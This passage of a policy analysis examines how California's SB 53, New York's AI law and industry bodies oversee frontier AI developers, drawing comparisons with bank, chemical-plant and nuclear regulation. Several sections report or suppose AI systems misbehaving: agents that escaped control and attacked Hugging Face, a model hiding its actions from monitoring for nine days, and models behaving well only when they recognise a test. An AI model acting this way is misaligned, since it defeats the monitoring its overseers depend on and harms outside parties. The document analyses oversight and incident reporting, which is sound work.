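Some evidence points the other way. The economists Nicola Cetorelli and James Traina estimated in 2018 that the living-will rules raised the affected banks' yearly cost of capital by 0.22 percentage points. They interpreted this as a sign that investors had become less confident of a government rescue. The banks also simplified their structures and set aside cash where a failing subsidiary might need it. The reviews therefore changed how the banks were organised, but nobody has tested whether they would prevent a crisis. An approval power over AI frameworks would probably also produce visible changes in what companies do, but little evidence about whether it prevents catastrophes.

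The table compares each body's powers under the law on the firms' plans, or under the older laws that California's Attorney General has used.

| Body | Can it enter or test? | Can it reject the plan? | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | No | No | None of its own |
| California Attorney General | No, but can issue subpoenas and sue | No | $1 million per violation of SB 53; court orders under other laws |
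| New York's DIGIT | No | No | $1,000 a day for failing to register |
| New York Attorney General | No, but can investigate and sue | No | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Federal Reserve and FDIC | Yes, through bank examiners | Yes, if both agree | Limits on growth; forced sales |

### Outside readers and the missing risk tiers

The public can read every AI framework, which makes up for some of the state's limits. If a developer's framework and model reports take a day to read, one person could cover ten developers in two working weeks. Reading 11,740 plant plans at the same speed would take about 47 years, and much of the detail would be closed to the public.

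The Midas Project, a small nonprofit that watches AI companies and supported SB 53 when it was a bill, has been reading OpenAI's documents in this way. In February 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI denied this and said that the wording of its safety policy was ambiguous. The state would not tell Fortune (2026) whether it was investigating.

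In May OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. The company promised to assess every new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each kind, it would place the model in one of three tiers, each requiring particular safeguards.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Midas found in September that OpenAI had published no tier for any of them and had instead assessed them under its older Preparedness Framework. The framework covers cyberattacks, for which OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating, but according to Midas it includes no assessment of loss of control. So the published reports lacked the assessment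 most relevant to the escape in July.

OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with SB 53. It describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices meet legal requirements. That answer would be stronger if the newer document only described existing practice. Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, points out that the law lets companies choose their own rules but then requires them to follow those rules. If OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, a court would have to decide whether that was enough. SB 53 separately requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, so it is hard to see how complete silence about loss of control could comply.

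California has announced no SB 53 penalty over either allegation. When it sued OpenAI in November, it cited two other laws on the first page of its complaint, the Unfair Competition Law and a public-nuisance statute. The suit is mainly about the escaped agents and OpenAI's statements about safety, so this doesn't mean California rejected Midas's argument. But nine months after the first allegation, the public still didn't know whether a developer could breach its own framework in this way without paying a penalty.

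An outside reader can tell when a promised document is missing, but it is much harder to tell when a published test was badly run. Late amendments to SB 53 also removed assessments of internally used models from public view and excluded contractors from the law's whistleblower protections. Spangler reports that New York's Attorney General has tried to get more information from inside the companies by advertising a portal where technology workers can report dangerous practices.

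Volunteers also choose which developers to watch, and they may overlook a less famous one with a weaker framework. Midas's allegations concern OpenAI, as does the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a website that grades the company on its 2025 agreement with California. The agreement required OpenAI's nonprofit parent to add a director who did not also sit on the company's board, and the parent did so about six weeks before the deadline. The site counts this as meeting the requirement but not its intent, because only two of the parent's eleven directors are now independent of the company's board. Readers can verify that number without accepting the site's grade.

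### What a fine costs a developer

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing, or about $128,000 a minute. At that rate, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million equals 7.8 minutes of revenue, and New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation equals 23 minutes.

The fine is small even compared with the gain from releasing a model sooner. Suppose a new model would add 5% to Anthropic's sales. Each day of delay would then cost the company about $9 million, so a company that cared only about money would rather pay the maximum fine than delay the release by three hours. Late in the process, lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, but even $10 million would equal only about one day of lost sales.

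The total fine depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of OpenAI's missing tiers separately, three releases with four kinds of risk each would make twelve violations, for a maximum of $12 million. The European Union's AI Act avoids this problem by capping fines at a share of sales, which for developers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide yearly sales. That is about 11 days of sales, and for Anthropic it would be roughly 2,000 times California's maximum fine.

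Defenders of the state laws can reply that fines were never the main threat. A finding that a company broke its own safety promises could bring bad publicity, lawsuits and lost customers, which may cost more than $1 million. In its case against OpenAI, California is seeking court orders to change the company's practices and the surrender of profits from the alleged violations. It is also seeking fines, but these are only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, or about one second of Anthropic's sales, so the court orders and the loss of profits are the greater threat to OpenAI.

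Private groups can also sue, although New York's act itself gives them no right to do so. In November 2026 four advocacy organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under California's Unfair Competition Law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The court may well refuse, but a company has to take even a small chance of such an order more seriously than a $1 million fine.

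Publicity seems to influence developers more after dramatic events than after missing paperwork. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI made this request a month after the Hugging Face attack became public, though it had once opposed the law. But the February press coverage of OpenAI's alleged breach did not stop it from releasing three models without the promised tiers.

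Customers may have less influence when there are only a few suppliers. A bank that distrusts one leading developer can move to another, but if OpenAI is right that every major laboratory has trouble controlling its agents, the bank won't avoid the problem by switching. A customer's threat to switch works best when customers can tell that one developer is clearly safer than its rivals.

Wells Fargo's case suggests a better-targeted sanction than a fine. The agencies restricted the bank's growth until it fixed the plan, so they didn't need to estimate how large a fine would deter a bank of that size. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a ban on releasing a new model until it had published the missing assessment. New York's registration rule can keep out a large developer for failing to file or pay, but not for having a poor framework.

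### Several governments watching the same companies

The same few companies answer to many authorities. Boone notes that at least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users when California did. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* reports that Florida's suit also seeks to hold the company's chief executive personally liable. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself.

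This adds less scrutiny of catastrophic risk than one might expect from the number of authorities involved. Florida's lawyers are asking about a mass shooting, children's safety and deceptive trade practices, and their work does not establish whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The FTC's inquiry is more relevant because it reportedly covers safety incidents and safeguards, but its legal question is whether companies misled or harmed consumers.

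Where the authorities do cover the same risk, the value of a second one depends on what it can do that the first cannot. If New York and California each receive the same two-page incident report, the second reader may catch something the first missed, but neither can visit the developer to check. If Illinois sees an auditor's findings, California obtains internal messages by subpoena and the European Commission tests the model, they could together learn much more than any would alone, but only if they share what they find. New York's act lets DIGIT pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and exempts what it passes on from the state's public-records law.

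Regulators with overlapping duties can also hinder each other. In the bank reviews, each agency alone would have rejected six plans, but they had to agree, so they rejected five. State AI regulators don't need each other's consent, so a cautious office in one state can't block a stricter one in another. But each could still assume that someone else is doing the hard technical work, and they are recruiting from the same small group of experts.

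Having several authorities also means that some oversight can continue if one authority loses its powers. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump announced a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and a White House official complained to Spangler of "a patchwork of conflicting state laws". If a court struck down New York's act, DIGIT would stop receiving reports, but California could continue its case against OpenAI under laws much older than SB 53.

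## What firms can learn from one another

The safety teams of eight AI developers can all know one another and read every published framework, which no plant manager could do with thousands of other plants. But the developers compete for the same customers, so they may be reluctant to share their mistakes, which often hold the most useful lessons. Anthropic and Meta did not disclose that their models had got into other organisations' systems until after OpenAI revealed a similar incident in July 2026. California's law had not required any of the three companies to report these incidents.

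In peer learning, a firm uses other firms' findings to improve its own practice. Suppose a developer discovers that its model behaves well in a safety test only because it recognises the test. A rival could learn this by talking to the developer's engineers, hiring one of them, or reading a published report. A regulator or industry institute could also collect such findings from many firms and share them.

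AI staff change jobs often, and California doesn't enforce most agreements that bar them from joining a competitor. Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in May 2024. People also move between the companies and the groups that advise governments. *Trust but Verify* says in its author notes that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. Trade-secret law forbids engineers from taking confidential methods to a new employer, so they mostly bring general judgement, such as which kinds of test tend to miss problems.

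### How plants learned from one another

The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act created two bodies to help plants with their plans. The Office of Technical Assistance sends advisers to plants for free and does not share what they see with state inspectors. The Toxics Use Reduction Institute, at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, trains the planners who certify the plans, pays for trials of new methods and runs a laboratory.

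A metal-finishing shop that wants to stop using a toxic solvent can send the laboratory some of its greasy parts. Staff test several water-based cleaners on the parts and record which one removes that kind of grease from that metal. They put the results in a public database, so the next shop with the same problem can start from them. Consultants who certify plans for several plants also carry ideas from one plant to another.

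The institute has also brought competitors together. When the European Union decided to ban most lead in electronics from July 2006, New England manufacturers all needed to know whether lead-free solder would hold, and none could gain much by keeping the answer from the others. The institute helped set up a consortium in which the companies built and tested circuit boards together and shared the results.

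Bui and Kapon estimated how much this knowledge spread between states. For each of 6,486 plants, they calculated the share of plants in the same industry in other states that could get advice or training from a state programme. A chemical plant in Nebraska, which had no programme until 1997, would have scored 0.7 if 70% of chemical plants in other states could get such help. If releases at plants in states without a programme fell as this share rose, knowledge had probably spread between states.

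When the share rose by ten percentage points, the average plant's releases fell by about 10%. In states that adopted programmes late, they fell by about 18%, although those states' own programmes had no measurable effect. For plants in bordering states, a ten-point rise went with a further fall of only about 1%, and in the late-adopting states Bui and Kapon detected no effect of proximity. They concluded that plants learned mainly through their industries and much less from their neighbours.

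The industry effect was about twice as strong for chemicals that the Clean Air Act did not regulate, but it shrank by roughly 6% of its original size each year. Where states provided technical assistance, releases of these chemicals were about a fifth lower. The assistance had no clear effect on total releases, and government seminars had no clear effect on either measure.

Bui and Kapon did not observe anyone passing on advice. Their model controls for nationwide year-to-year changes, but not for changes that affected only one industry. If a supplier introduced a cleaner printing press just as more states began to offer advice, the resulting fall in printers' releases would look like peer learning. The industry groups were also broad. Makers of food cans and makers of plumbing fittings both count as fabricated metal producers, but they don't compete for customers, so they can help each other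 without losing business.

### What changes with only a few firms

AI developers belong to one industry, and several have their headquarters in or near San Francisco. In a group of ten developers, each head of safety can know all the others. The Risk Management Program covers 11,740 plants, too many for their staff to all know one another, so they need an institute or a trade association to put them in touch.

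Developers can also learn from each other's published frameworks. A developer that has written a vague section on internal use can see in an afternoon how its rivals handled the same topic. Massachusetts plants, by contrast, keep their plans on site, where competitors cannot read them. It is also easier to notice who takes without giving in a small group. If one of eight companies contributes nothing for a year, the other seven can stop sharing with it, whereas a plant that did the same among thousands would go unnoticed.

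But a small group of firms runs fewer experiments. Suppose each firm has a 5% chance each year of discovering a particular flaw in a common safety test. At least one of 450 plants would almost certainly find it, while the chance that at least one of eight developers would is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%.

That calculation may understate AI developers' chances of finding a flaw, because a developer may test its models far more often than a plant reviews its chemicals. If each of the eight developers had a 30% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that at least one would find it would rise to 94%. But that figure holds only if the developers' chances are independent. If all eight use much the same method, they may all miss the flaw, however many tests they run. The shortage of experiments therefore matters most for rare accidents and for mistakes that the whole industry shares.

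A framework is also a limited source of lessons, because it describes what a company intends to do. A rival would often learn more from hearing that a safeguard had failed. Companies' reasons for secrecy vary with the finding. A developer loses little by telling rivals about a jailbreak, an input that gets past a model's safeguards, since each company must protect its own models anyway. Explaining which training method made a model deceptive is riskier, because it may reveal how the developer trains its best models. An account of how managers ignored a warning contains no trade secret, but it could help someone suing the company. Voluntary sharing will therefore cover jailbreaks much better than management failures.

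### How nuclear operators learned from one another

American nuclear power offers the best evidence that a small industry can learn from its own failures. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, but recognised the problem in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged his company to send operators new instructions, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. In March 1979, a valve stuck open there, the operators made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

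The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how it worked. The institute collected reports of unusual events from every plant, picked out the important ones and told all the operators what to change. Every year or two it sent a team to each plant for about two weeks. The team included experienced staff on loan from other utilities, who brought what they learned back to their own companies.

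INPO kept its plant grades from the public, but chief executives learned at a yearly meeting how their plants compared with everyone else's. They cared because, after Three Mile Island, each utility believed that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them, however well they ran their own plants. Rees's title refers to this shared risk.

Emergency shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to fewer than two a year in the early 1990s. Rees gives INPO much of the credit for the industry's improvement. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules in the same years, and every American operator belonged to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

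Peer pressure also had limits. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting it to change. In 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner a scathing assessment, and its top executives left. The institute's criticism worked when a regulator that could close the plant backed it.

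AI developers lack several of the conditions that helped INPO. Most importantly, they compete directly with one another, whereas most utilities in the 1980s were regional monopolies. A Georgia utility lost no customers by helping one in Ohio, but OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to the same businesses. Competition doesn't always end such cooperation, since INPO survived when many states opened their electricity markets in the late 1990s. But by then its members had been cooperating for almost twenty years. They also sold identical electricity, so sharing a maintenance lesson did not give a rival a better product.

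AI developers also face weaker regulators. Neither California nor New York can shut down a developer for running its models badly, the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant. Nuclear operators also had to belong to INPO to get cover from the industry's mutual insurer, which considered INPO's assessments when setting premiums. AI has no comparable insurer. Finally, reactors changed slowly, so a lesson about a valve stayed useful for decades, whereas a lesson about one AI model may be out of date within a year.

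Like the utilities, developers can be hurt to some extent by one another's accidents. After OpenAI's agents attacked another company, California politicians proposed limits on all the fastest-moving laboratories. But unlike a utility in the 1980s, a developer can also gain customers from a rival that has an accident.

### What AI developers share

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that started in July 2023, is AI's closest equivalent to INPO. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported in March 2025 that every member had signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. INPO included every American nuclear operator, but the Forum does not include xAI, the only developer that Epoch AI's mid-2025 estimates put clearly over the computing threshold.

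The agreement covers three kinds of information, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026):

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data;
- threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models;
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or the ability to act without human control.

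A member may use the information it receives only for safety and security, for example to write better tests or to train a known weakness out of a model. Without this limit, a company might fear that warning its rivals about a dangerous capability would show them how to build a more powerful model.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security weaknesses and improved safety procedures. The Forum also used the exchange to write guidance on requests that could serve either legitimate science or an attack, and it plans to invite non-member developers. The update gives no count of the items shared and names no safeguard that a member changed as a result, so it does not show how much the companies learned from the exchange.

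The agreement has no category for management failures, such as a security team that overlooked an alarm. INPO's visiting teams looked for that kind of failure. The Forum has no inspectors or grades, and its members decide what to send.

OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models and published the results in August 2025. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests, while OpenAI's o3 generally did well. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer many factual questions when they were unsure, while its own models answered more often and made more errors.

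Such tests address one weakness of a small industry, because a rival brings different methods and has no reason to overlook a flaw. The two companies could also check whether their tests gave sensible results on models the tests were not designed for. But both companies were testing models already on sale. Narayan (2026) notes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that the OpenAI agents involved in the July 2026 incident mostly ran on an unreleased research model. For such tests to find problems before release, a company would have to let a competitor examine its unreleased model, which is its most valuable secret.

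### Anonymous reports about eight known companies

California and New York will each publish a yearly summary of critical safety incidents without naming the companies. According to the law firm Goodwin, California's summary must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The New York State Senate's text requires the new state office to publish a list of the large developers that have registered, so anyone trying to work out which company an incident report describes can start from a short official list.

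In one hypothetical summary, a developer discovers one spring that a new coding model hid its actions from monitoring for nine days during internal use, then delays the model's release by three weeks. In another, equally detailed summary, a refrigerated warehouse leaks 400 pounds of ammonia during a valve repair one spring, and two workers need treatment. The table uses invented numbers to show how quickly an outsider could narrow down the source of each.

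| Detail about the warehouse | Plants that fit | Detail about the developer | Developers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| It belongs to the federal programme | 12,000 | It is a large frontier developer | 8 |
| It cools with ammonia | 2,000 | It was preparing a new model that spring | 4 |
| It repaired a valve that spring | 700 | The model was mainly for coding | 2 |
| Two workers needed treatment | 700, since outsiders can't check | The release came three weeks late | 1 |

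A yes-or-no detail that fits half the candidates cuts the list in half. Three such details can single out one of eight developers, because 2³ is 8. Singling out one of 12,000 plants takes about fourteen, because 2¹³ is only 8,192. A rival developer starts with only seven candidates, because it can rule itself out.

The state could remove details until nobody could identify the company. In this case, it might have to publish only that one model deceived its developer. Other developers would not learn what kind of monitoring had failed or how to check their own. Statistical agencies often withhold counts below about five or ten to protect people's identities. If California followed that rule, it might have to withhold every number in its report.

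Waiting three or four years and combining incidents in one report would better hide which firm each came from. A factory could still use such a report because its tanks and valves would be much the same, but an AI developer would probably have replaced both the model and the monitoring system by then.

Reports could also come from many more organisations. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue for independent reporting that also covers open models and AI agents outside the frontier companies. By early 2026, people had deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for such agents. If thousands of businesses reported when an agent misbehaved, a summary could describe each case in detail without revealing the business. The summary would still reveal the developer if readers could recognise the model, and it would contain little about models that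 developers use only in-house.

INPO gave its members the details and kept them from the public. A state office or the Frontier Model Forum could do the same, and the companies that most need the lesson would get it within days. But the public would have to trust a private exchange between the companies it wants the law to control, and the companies' lawyers would have to keep the exchange within competition law. California could not simply forward its reports to rival developers under the present act. Goodwin lists the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies as permitted recipients.

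The chemical industry shows that firms can learn from accident reports that name the company involved. Under the Risk Management Program, each plant's plan includes its accident history, so readers can see which plant had an accident. After the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed fifteen workers in or near temporary trailers, the US Chemical Safety Board published a detailed account that named the company. The board recommended new guidance on where to put trailers, and the oil industry's trade association issued that guidance in 2007. The board could not fine anyone, and federal law barred people from using its conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

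After a serious AI incident, naming the company but keeping the investigators' conclusions out of court seems better than anonymity. Readers would probably identify the company anyway, so the state would lose little by naming it and could publish enough detail for other firms to act on. The protection should cover only the investigators' conclusions, as it did in the chemical industry, so that victims could still use other evidence in court.

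Near misses are different because a company that kept quiet about one might never be found out. Pilots in the United States can send confidential reports of safety problems to NASA, which removes names before sharing them and cannot punish anyone. A pilot who reports promptly can often avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and treats whether reports go to a regulator or to an agency without regulatory powers as an important design choice. A similar system for AI could send the full account of a near miss to other developers and publish only the general lesson.

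### An incident outside SB 53's definitions

An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The site also reported that the act did not cover the later disclosures from Anthropic and Meta.

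California's first yearly summary does not have to mention the best-known AI safety incident of 2026, because the attack fell outside the act's definitions. Another developer could read the whole summary without learning that it should check its own test environments.

In this case the developers found out anyway, because OpenAI disclosed the incident. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that other companies' executives publicly pressed OpenAI for details and that it promised a technical report for everyone. Matias and Zhang write that developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before, so firms were learning from one another within days of the first case becoming public.

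Mission Local reports that OpenAI detected irregular activity in May. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers models' ability to act without human control, so OpenAI could have used it to warn the other members at that point. There is no public record of whether it did. If it did, the warning did not lead Anthropic or Meta to disclose their incidents before July.

The July case also became public partly because it had a victim outside the company. If agents had escaped but been caught before reaching anyone else, the lesson for other developers would have been much the same, but no outsider could have raised the alarm.

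Even after the disclosure, outsiders learned only part of what had gone wrong. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, to investigate, but Mission Local reports that the company limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Rivals could therefore learn a good deal about how the agents behaved, but little about why OpenAI had not stopped them sooner.

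In September, OpenAI reported six more cases of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour and said it would publish such reports regularly, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Regular reports give competitors a steady source of lessons, but OpenAI chooses which cases to include.

Other companies do not automatically learn from an incident that a developer reports to a government. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research institute GovAI, notes that OpenAI notified European Union authorities of the July incident. But European rules do not require an independent investigation, or require developers to share lessons routinely with the industry. GovAI recommends requiring both for serious cases, and extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to models in training, testing or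 internal use. It also proposes trying safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly from some penalties.

OpenAI has asked California for a narrower change. Constantin reports that the company wants SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation and to define an incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. These changes would have covered the July attack, and the word "could" might extend them to some failed attempts. They would probably not cover an agent that escaped its test environment but threatened only OpenAI's own systems, although other developers could learn just as much from such a case.

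The Frontier Model Forum prefers that companies share information about near misses voluntarily. It argues that overly broad reporting duties could bury important reports under trivial ones, and that companies will share less with one another if doing so can trigger a legal duty to report.

The volume of reports is less of a worry in a small industry. If eight developers each reported fifty near misses a year, the state would receive 400 reports, or fewer than two per working day, and a small team could read them all. At the same rate, 12,000 plants would send 600,000. Candour is a more serious worry, because a company can avoid reporting a near miss by never investigating it. A safe harbour would reduce the temptation to do this, provided that failing to keep records left the company worse off than reporting what they contained.

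Governor Newsom responded to the incidents in September by ordering state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting* (2026). An order to agencies cannot change SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

### Sharing reports between states

According to AEI's comparison of the three state laws, Illinois's law also includes incident reporting, so large developers will soon send reports to three states. Narayan proposes that New York share its confidential AI safety reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. DIGIT is part of New York's financial regulator, and he argues that this would need no new legislation.

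California would benefit mainly from New York's shorter deadline for incident reports, because it could learn of an incident twelve days sooner if New York passed the report on at once. States without a frontier AI law would gain more, because they would otherwise see only the yearly public summaries. A state that uses AI agents to run hospitals or power systems might want to switch the agents off before the next summary appears.

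Combining the three states' reports would add few cases to learn from, because largely the same companies report to all three. An analyst who counted three reports of the same accident as three accidents would overstate the risk.

Each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely, and a company that expects its report to circulate widely may write less in it. New York could limit both problems by sending the full text only to states with technical staff and equally strong secrecy rules, and sending the rest a short warning.

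Narayan's platform would connect only governments, so a developer whose test environment had the same weakness would still have to wait for the yearly summary. It would hear sooner only if one of the states wrote a usable warning and sent it to every developer on New York's list.

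## Whether a few developers settle on the same safety norms

By December 2025, the safety policies published by five leading AI developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) had nearly all the same parts, though each company still decided for itself how dangerous a model must be before stronger safeguards apply. In a group this small, one company's change of policy can shift what counts as normal practice, for better or worse.

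### Why firms grow alike

Norm convergence means that firms' safety practices become more alike, at a higher or a lower standard. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field come to resemble one another even when nobody has shown that this makes them work better. They gave three causes: pressure from governments and others an organisation depends on, copying one another when nobody knows what works, and the shared training of professionals.

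Legal pressure reaches a small group more evenly. The OSHA standard gave thousands of plants the same duties, but inspectors seldom visit most of them, so one plant may follow the rule closely while another barely tries. SB 53 required every large frontier developer to write about the same ten topics, starting on the same day. When California subpoenas one developer, the others soon hear about it and can have their lawyers revise their frameworks before the state contacts them.

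Copying is also faster in a small group. DiMaggio and Powell predicted that organisations grow alike sooner when they have fewer visible models. Metal finishers tend to copy other metal finishers, and refrigerated warehouses other warehouses, so thousands of plants form many groups with different habits. AI developers had one main model, the frontier safety policy. METR introduced the idea in 2023, the first company tried it that September, and twelve companies had published a policy by December 2025. METR's *Published company policies* also offers example drafts that a newcomer can adapt.

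Industrial plants are alike because their staff have similar professional training, through engineering degrees and, in Massachusetts, planner certification. AI safety staff have no licence or standard course, but many have worked together. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI in 2021 (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of rival laboratories signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). Employees who agree can press for the same safeguards at each company.

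### Who decides what best practice is

New York's act, as published by the State Senate, requires a large developer to describe how it handles "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry consensus best practices". California's law has a nearly identical clause.

Chemical plants have a similar duty. Under the OSHA standard, an employer must document that its equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". For an ammonia warehouse, this mostly means following standards from the International Institute of Ammonia Refrigeration. Committees of engineers, equipment makers, plant owners and others write such standards. Under the American National Standards Institute's usual rule for safety standards, no single interest group should hold more than a third of a committee's seats. If one warehouse stops replacing its relief valves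 on schedule, the standard stays the same and the warehouse is in breach.

The consensus among AI developers is largely whatever they already do. Suppose all five leading companies promise to stop developing a model whose risks they cannot control, and two of them later drop the promise. Another company that never made the promise could then argue that the industry has no consensus on it. The two companies would also have weakened the standard by which the state would judge them.

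SB 53's findings state that major developers had established published frameworks as "an industry best practice". *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules and real cases, reproduces this finding, then labels the French company Mistral's thin model documentation a violation, partly because it disclosed less than the leading developers did. A legislative finding imposes no duty, but the example shows how easily the leading developers' practices become the standard for others.

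The clause also mentions national and international standards, so the state has a reply to the charge of circularity. The US government's AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 both come from outside the leading laboratories. But they mainly cover identifying, measuring and managing an organisation's risks. Neither sets a limit on how much help a model may give with a biological weapon before its developer must act.

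Independent experts drafted the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2024 and 2025 after consulting about a thousand participants, including the developers. A company can sign the code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, though the act still applies to Meta. METR's comparison quotes a measure that requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each serious risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

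The developer still chooses where to draw that line. The code also calls for "state-of-the-art" evaluations, and the same few companies develop much of the state of the art. So the code gives developers an outside standard for how to build a framework, but only a weak one for how strict to make it.

ARI wants a federal law that would let agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the standards. It suggests that the standards could draw on best practices from the companies' own commitments. They would still start from what companies do, but an agency could choose the strictest version and keep it in force after the companies had backed away from it.

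### Where the published frameworks agree and differ

METR's December 2025 comparison can serve as a baseline because it came out weeks before SB 53 took effect. METR checked twelve companies' policies for nine common elements. The table separates the five developers that almost certainly fall under the state laws from the other seven.

| Element of the policy | Five leading developers | Other seven companies |
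|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 5 | 4 |
| Security for model weights | 5 | 6 |
| Safeguards on released models | 5 | 7 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 5 | 4 |
| Conditions for halting development | 4 | 4 |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 4 | 3 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 4 | 5 |
| Internal or external accountability | 5 | 7 |
| A process for updating the policy | 5 | 7 |

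The leading five companies had 42 of a possible 45 elements (93%), and xAI was the only one missing any. The other seven had 47 of 63 (75%). The companies nearest the frontier were therefore the most alike before any state required these elements.

Their limits on biological weapons were also similar. Anthropic's threshold was a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use such weapons. OpenAI's referred to a "novice" with basic relevant training, and Microsoft's "high" level included significant help to someone of medium skill. Either copying or expert advice could explain the similarity. Biologists may agree that the danger rises sharply once a graduate could make such a weapon.

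The companies differed more on what they would do about a dangerous model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that frameworks varied in their risk tiers, how often they required tests, and how comprehensive their safeguards were. For instance, some developers might delete a dangerous model's weights, while others would only pause development. Frameworks also differed in the buffer they left between a test result and the threshold. If a developer expects a model to become dangerous at a score of 80, it might act at 60 in case the test has missed something, while one with no buffer would wait for 80.

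Developers can settle on the same safety practices even if those practices are poor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

If "best practice" in the consensus clause means the best that any developer does on each point, those results suggest the state could expect far more than even the top company offered, without asking for anything the industry had not tried. If it means what most developers do, the standard would be much lower. The word "consensus" favours the lower standard, and even a framework that met the higher one would earn barely half the available marks.

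The legally required documents became fuller in 2026, after SB 53 took effect, but the EU code probably explains much of the change. For example, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the same four risks that every signatory to the EU code must assess. One of them, harmful manipulation, is not in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so OpenAI had no reason to add it for California alone.

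Anthropic weakened a prominent voluntary promise to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. Version 3 of its policy, adopted in February 2026, instead separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. That reason concerns competition rather than SB 53, but the revision still removed one of the clearest commitments to halt development among the four leading developers.

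### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

Other developers have made similar exceptions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The company must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Google DeepMind's framework from the same year says that the company's adoption of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt them.

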